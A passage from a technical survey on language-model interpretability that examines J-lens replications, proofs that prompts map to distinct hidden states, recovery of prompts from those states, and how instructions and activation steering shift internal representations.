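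Exchanging "France" and "China" also changed several facts at once in these models. To check whether the edit was specific to those two countries, the developer applied it to a question about Germany's capital. The answer stayed "Berlin" in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the probability of "Beijing" rose to 0.72 in the largest Gemma model. The edit seems to have replaced European countries in general with China in that model.

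The finding about Spanish did not hold in these models. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the name of the language, as in Sonnet, but also made the models continue the passage in French. Removing a fixed set of word directions from the largest Gemma model reduced its performance on multi-step reasoning by 36%, hardly more than the 32% for random directions. *JLence* suggests that reasoning and routine writing become separate only in much larger models. But Gurnee's group removed the strongest words at each position instead of a fixed set, so the failure can't be attributed to size alone.

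Nanda and two junior researchers reproduced several results on Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 prompts to compute the lens. They recovered the unspoken words in the multilingual questions, where swaps also worked, and the concepts behind misspelled words. Attempts to change which item the model reported having thought of had a weak positive effect. Their tests of rhyme planning and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks this could be because they made errors or because the model was less capable.

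For questions with an unspoken step, swapping the intermediate word seemed to work at first, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. This would be expected if swapping "France" worked only because its vector resembles the one for "Paris", an explanation Gurnee's group had ruled out for Sonnet. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy to reveal separate steps. Nanda is convinced that models store intermediate concepts in this way, but expects the J-lens to miss some of them and produce many false positives, which would make it better for generating hypotheses about a model's behavior than for confirming them.

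The Qwen experiments also showed how much the readout depends on the model's vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for Chinese expressions such as "what does it mean" and "this sentence", and these tokens ranked high on ambiguous text. For example, they ranked high at the line break after a line of verse that could have been prose, and "poem" or "song" followed a few layers later. Steering the model away from these tokens made it recognize puns and continue rhymes less often, but removing the tokens' vectors had little effect. Nanda calls the result preliminary and suspects that English-language models have similar states. The J-lens could not label such a state in a model whose vocabulary has no single token for it.

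## How far prompting resembles moving through a space

The J-lens and similar methods require access to a model's internal states. Most people who use language models can change only the text, and many of them describe prompting as moving through a space of meanings. *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (Chollet, 2023) gives a careful version of this picture. It starts from word2vec, where adding the same vector to many male nouns seemed to produce their female counterparts. Chollet argues that a language model has learned millions of far more complicated functions of the same kind, which he calls vector programs. In his account, the prompt "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare" works like a search query, in which "rewrite in the style of" is the key that locates a program, and "Shakespeare" and the poem are the program's inputs.

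In Chollet's account, the space of programs is continuous, so a slightly different request, such as "lyrically rephrase this text", leads to a nearby program that does almost the same thing. Prompt engineering is then a search for the program that works best. Chollet calls this "only a mental model" and recommends keeping several in mind. Some users go further and treat the words of a prompt as coordinates. They advise using a few precise words where the model might otherwise go wrong, and leaving out detailed instructions.

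Other writers compare prompting to magic rather than to moving through a space. Willison (2022), in *Is the AI spell-casting metaphor harmful or helpful?*, compares people who write prompts to wizards who collect spells without knowing why they work. Nerlich (2024), in *How to do things with prompts*, is reminded of the magic words that the anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski studied in the Trobriand Islands. *magic for english majors* calls prompting close to magic and points out that there is "no index or map" to what the models know.

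If prompting is like moving through a continuous space, a small change in wording should have a small effect, but if it is like casting a spell, one wrong syllable may make it fail. The spatial comparison combines four claims that researchers can test separately: each word has a fixed place, similar wordings give similar internal states, a prompt shifts the state in a definite direction, and the right words can produce any state.

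### A fixed place for each word

A word has a fixed place only in the table of token embeddings, because every later layer can change its vector according to the context. Even in the table, the neighborhoods of some tokens may be irregular. Chollet's account allows for a new space in every layer, so it doesn't depend on words having fixed places, but the advice to use words as coordinates does.

A prompt corresponds to many points in a model's vector space, not one. In a model with 32 layers, a prompt of 20 tokens produces 640 vectors, one for each token after each layer. Researchers often treat the vector at the last token as the prompt's state, because the model predicts the next token from it. But the tokens that follow can attend to every earlier position, so the model can also use information from the rest of the prompt that the last vector doesn't hold.

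### Different prompts, different states

A map on which many different prompts shared the same point would be of little use. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in standard transformers this almost surely doesn't happen. For two prompts *s* and *s′*, they consider

h(θ) = ‖**r**(s; θ) − **r**(s′; θ)‖²

where θ stands for all the model's parameters and **r** is the final vector at the last token. The function h is zero exactly when the two prompts collide.

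Every operation in such a model is smooth enough to make h "real-analytic", which means that near any point it equals a power series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as x² − 1 is zero at only two points of a line. A single parameter setting that separates the two prompts rules out the first case. If the prompts end in different tokens, switching off the layers separates them, because only the last token's embedding and position remain. If they differ earlier, an attention head can separate them by copying the first differing token to the end. Parameters drawn at random therefore have zero probability of producing a collision.

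Nikolaou and colleagues show that the probability of prompts colliding is still zero after any finite number of training steps, because a step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of parameter space but can't flatten a region with volume into one with no volume.

The proof assumes starting weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution, smooth activation functions such as GELU, and training steps of limited size. Deliberately giving two tokens the same embedding would break the result. A "prompt" here means a sequence of tokens, so "advanced" as one token and "advanced" split into "advance" and "d" count as different prompts.

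The proof also treats the numbers in a model as exact, but real models round them. A vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, so at 16 bits per entry it can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values. Each position in a prompt can hold any of about 2¹⁷ tokens, so there are more possible prompts of 4,000 tokens than possible vectors, and some of these prompts must produce the same vector. The guarantee is therefore not absolute on a real computer, though this hardly matters in practice because nearly all of these prompts would be gibberish.

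To look for collisions, the group took 100,000 prompts from web pages, Wikipedia, computer code and other text and compared all 5 billion pairs. They counted two vectors as the same if they were less than 10⁻⁶ apart, and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two vectors was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. Models with weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits had no collisions either.

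In a second test, they added every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, to each of the ten prompts with the closest vectors, and again found no collisions. The paper reports more than 343 billion pairs per model. That figure fits Gemma-3-1B's large vocabulary, but GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give about 13 billion pairs if each prompt's continuations are compared only with one another. Neither test focused on long prompts that differ in a single early word, where a near-collision seems most likely.

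### Recovering the text

If every prompt has its own state, it should be possible to recover the prompt from the state. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SIPIT, which needs one layer's vectors at every position. The first vector depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until one reproduces that vector. It then keeps this token and tries candidates for the second position, and so on. For 20 tokens of GPT-2 text, this takes at most about a million trials, while testing whole prompts would take up to 10⁹⁴.

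SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. It uses gradients to choose which tokens to try, and a version that tried them in random order took more than an hour per prompt. With 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered 50 prompts of 10 tokens while trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position. In principle the last vector alone identifies the whole prompt, but the group has no efficient way to recover the text from it.

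Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search on GPT-2. For each position, they adjusted an artificial embedding until it reproduced the known vector, then looked for the nearest real tokens. They recovered 66.9% of 10-token web texts exactly with their standard settings and 97.5% with their most thorough settings. They attribute the improvement to the larger number of candidate tokens, but the thorough settings also allowed twice as many adjustment steps, which alone raised the rate to about 84%.

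The search failed mostly on common function words, which have many close neighbors in the embedding table. It almost always got words with more content right. SIPIT made no errors on a sample of the same kind of text, so the failures come from the search rather than from two texts sharing a state.

### Why distinct states need not follow meaning

These results show that a model's states preserve the exact wording of a prompt, but not that prompts with similar meanings have states that are close together. Suppose a model assigned the value 5.00 to "Shorten this text", 812.40 to "Make this text shorter" and 5.01 to "Feed the cat". Anyone with the full list could recover each prompt from its value, because all three values are different, but the two requests for a shorter text are far apart.

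Nikolaou and colleagues suspect that their closest pairs of prompts overlapped in meaning. That would fit the spatial picture, but the theorem would hold even if they didn't. Two prompts may also have similar vectors because they end alike, since in GPT-2 small the last three tokens of a text determine most of the last vector.

Chollet's account also assumes that a point halfway between two others has an intermediate meaning, because attention builds new vectors by averaging old ones. Attention does average vectors, but a learned matrix transforms them first, and MLP layers then apply non-linear functions. The blended country names in the J-lens experiments are a counterexample, because the state in the later layers switched abruptly from one country to the other.

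### What an instruction does to the state

The third claim, that a prompt pushes the state in a definite direction, has better support. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave models the same material with different instructions. For example, they asked about each of 1,920 short stories "What topic is this text about?" and then "What emotion does this text express?" They recorded the vector at the prompt's last token in every layer and looked for a single map that would turn all the topic vectors into emotion vectors. They tested three text models and three models that also accept images, all with up to about 8 billion parameters, on six sets of texts or images.

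They fitted five kinds of map, each more flexible than the one before:

1. A shift, which adds the same vector to every state.
2. A shift with a rotation or reflection and one overall change of scale.
3. The same, but with a separate change of scale along each axis.
4. An affine map, which combines a shift with any matrix and can therefore mix the entries of a vector freely.
5. A non-linear map, in the form of a small neural network.

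They scored each map on material they had not used to fit it, by the share of the change it explained:

share explained = 1 − (squared error with the map) / (squared error without it)

A joyful story might be at (1, 0) and a sad one at (−1, 0) under the topic question, and at (5, 2) and (−1, 2) under the emotion question. The average change is (2, 2), so the best single shift predicts (3, 2) and (1, 2). This reduces the squared error from 24 to 8, which explains 67% of the change. But the shift leaves the stories 2 units apart, while the emotion question moved them from 2 units apart to 6. It therefore misses the added separation between joy and sadness, which is the difference the emotion question is about. Stretching the horizontal axis threefold before the shift would fit both points exactly.

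The real results followed this pattern. On average, a shift explained the largest share of the change, especially in early layers, and affine maps added the next largest share. But a shift cannot change the distances between stories, and affine maps were the first to come close to the arrangement the second instruction produced.

The group then ran the model with the first instruction, replaced the last token's vector in one layer with its mapped version, and let the model answer. Shifts moved the answers considerably toward the second instruction, and each more flexible map moved them further.

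In examples with photographs, the first instruction was "Are there people in this image?" and the second asked how many. In LLaVA-OneVision, a shift in layer 22 changed "yes" to numbers such as "four" and "five", but left "no" unchanged for photographs without people. Adding a rotation and a change of scale turned "no" into "0". When the first instruction was instead "What is the capital of France?", the shift produced "two" for nearly every photograph shown. The map with rotation and scaling gave different numbers for different photographs, most of them the same as when the researchers copied in the real vector. The shift seems to have conveyed that the answer should be a number of people, but not which number. Later layers could still attend to the photograph, so the map with rotation and scaling didn't necessarily supply the number.

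Cheng and Kriegeskorte conclude that an affine map describes well what an instruction does, since non-linear maps did little better. This comparison is weak because their non-linear network passes vectors with thousands of entries through only 512 hidden units. It therefore can't reproduce every affine map and may also miss non-linear structure. The researchers treat the network's contribution as a lower bound.

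The best map also depends on the text. When maps fitted for Llama-3-8B on the emotional stories were applied to passages in different writing styles, the shift explained much less of the change in deep layers. No single direction therefore represents an instruction equally well for every text.

### Rewording the instruction

The same method gives a more direct test of whether similar wordings have similar effects. Cheng and Kriegeskorte wrote three paraphrases of an instruction, fitted the maps to each, and checked how well these maps predicted the states for the original wording. For Llama-3-8B and the emotion question, the paraphrase maps predicted those states almost as well as maps fitted to the original in all but the earliest layers. For LLaVA-OneVision and a question about artistic style, this was true mainly in deeper layers.

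We would expect this if early layers process the particular words and later layers increasingly process the request. It supports Chollet's idea that a slightly different request leads to a nearby program, but the evidence covers only two combinations of model and task, and all the paraphrases were plain questions. Results may differ for unusual rewordings, since many SAE features behaved differently when researchers paraphrased reasoning or inserted trigger words.

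### A push that differs from token to token

Cheng and Kriegeskorte looked only at the last token of the prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, followed an instruction's effect through the whole response. They had a model write a response with an instruction, for instance to flatter the user, and then ran the same response through the model without the instruction. At each token *i*, the difference

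Δᵢ = **h**ᵢ(with the instruction) − **h**ᵢ(without it)

is the push that the instruction gives to the state.

The usual form of activation steering adds a fixed vector α**z** at every token, whereas the effect of a prompt varies from token to token. In Llama-3.2-3B, a flattery instruction pushed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. The push was consistently stronger at sentence boundaries and at points where the response could turn toward or away from flattery. It was also uneven for other traits and models.

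To imitate this, Heyman and Vandeputte let the strength depend on the state itself:

**h**ᵢ + α · ReLU(**w** · **h**ᵢ + b) · **z**

The direction **z** is still fixed, but the learned weights **w** and bias b determine how much of it each token receives. With α = 1, if **w** · **h**ᵢ + b is 3 at a full stop and −1 in the middle of a phrase, the full stop receives 3**z** and the token in the phrase receives none.

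They compared the methods by how strongly responses expressed three traits, one of them flattery. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 100. Because steering too hard makes text incoherent, they adjusted the strength of each method until its responses were as coherent as the prompted ones:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed push, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
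| Token-dependent push, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Fixed push, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-dependent push, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

In a single layer, the token-dependent push did better than the fixed one in all three models. With a push in every layer, the two were about equally good, and both were close to the prompt or better. Token-dependent strength is therefore part of how a prompt works, but the same behavior doesn't always require it. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that the model redistributes a fixed push in later layers.

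They also measured how closely each method reproduced the changes that the prompt itself makes to the model's internal states. In Llama-3.2-3B, from layer 10 onward, the token-dependent version applied in every layer matched the effect of a flattery instruction more closely than other instructions to flatter did. Instructions with the same purpose evidently produce noticeably different internal states, even if they lead to similar responses.

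A single direction was not enough for some instructions about format. Gemma-2-9B followed these 85.7% of the time when they were in the prompt, 71.9% with the best token-dependent push, and 13.4% with a fixed push in one layer. With no instruction, the figure was 11.4%. The test accounts for part of the gap, because five of the twelve instruction types include a detail, such as the number of sections, that one vector per type can't specify. But for several types, training hardly brought the states closer to the prompted ones, so those instructions probably act along more than one direction.

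### Smooth changes with sudden effects

Prompting and steering can also be compared by their effect on a model's answers. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe both as ways of changing how strongly a model favors a concept *c*, such as a certain persona, over its absence:

log odds of *c* = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

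Steering changes the first term, which is the model's tendency before it reads any examples. Examples in the prompt change the second term, because they are evidence for *c*. The two effects add up, and a sigmoid function turns the total into a probability.

Adding 1 to the total raises the probability from 2% to 5% if the total starts at −4, but from 38% to 62% if it starts at −0.5. The same small addition to a prompt can therefore barely change the probability in one case and reverse the most likely answer in another. The second case would look like a spell to a user, although the total changed smoothly in both.

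Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with up to 128 examples in the prompt. The predicted and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.98. This test is easier than predicting the effect of a new prompt, because most answers were a choice between "yes" and "no", and the researchers fitted the formula to some steering strengths and predicted others on the same tasks. The formula also covers only the model's answers, and two interventions that change the odds equally may leave the model in quite different internal states.

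### States that no prompt can produce

The fourth claim, that the right words can bring a model to any state, is false. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (April 2026), Mishra, Khashabi and Liu prove that almost no steered state can be reached with a prompt. Their argument builds on the proof that different prompts have different states. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a limited context length can read only a finite number of prompts, so prompts can produce only a finite number of states. The space of possible vectors is continuous, so prompts can produce almost none of the vectors in it.

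Mishra and colleagues prove that a steered state almost surely matches no state that a prompt produces. This holds for random steering vectors and for the common kind made by subtracting the average state of one set of prompts from that of another, provided each set contains at least two prompts. With one prompt in each, the vector would be **r**(x) − **r**(y), and adding it to the state for *y* would give exactly the state for *x*. Someone could also choose a vector that forces a match at one token, but the states would almost surely differ at the next.

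The assumptions are much the same as before, including smooth activation functions, random starting values and exact arithmetic, so the proof doesn't cover rounding. On a real computer, long prompts outnumber the vectors that 16-bit numbers can represent, so the simple counting argument can't settle whether prompts reach all of those vectors.

A bigger limitation is that the theorem covers only exact matches. Imagine that prompts could reach only the whole numbers on a line. Adding 0.37 to one of them gives a point that no prompt can reach, and so does adding 0.000001, which would hardly affect what the model does. If the reachable points were a thousandth apart, every steered state would be within 0.0005 of one of them. The theorem applies to all these cases, so it doesn't show that steering takes a model far from the states that prompts can reach. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches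 to future work.

The theorem also doesn't rule out a prompt that makes the model write the same text as steering does, because a model chooses words by their scores, and many different internal states can give the same word the highest score. Heyman and Vandeputte's comparison shows that prompts and steering can produce a trait to a similar degree, whether or not the underlying states are ever the same.

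### A more exact picture

Each word has a fixed place only in the input table. Advice to use words as coordinates may still lead to good prompts, but not because the words keep their positions.

The second claim is partly right. Paraphrases had similar effects in the later layers of two models, so trying paraphrases of a prompt is a sensible way to look for a better one. They can still produce sharply different answers if the model is close to switching from one answer to another. The proof about distinct states is no evidence either way.

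For the third claim, "direction" is a fair first approximation. An instruction moves the states for similar texts in a common direction, but it also rearranges them, and how strongly it moves them varies from token to token. More exactly, an instruction gives later tokens something to attend to, and the resulting change in their states is roughly an affine map for a given kind of text. This makes an instruction closer to Chollet's idea of a program than to a location in a space, because it changes how the model processes other text.

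Prompts cannot exactly produce every possible internal state of a model, at least when the arithmetic is done without rounding. It is still unknown whether a prompt can come close enough to a given state to have the same effect. Comparing prompts to spells doesn't answer that question, though it correctly suggests that people often have to find an effective wording by trial and error.
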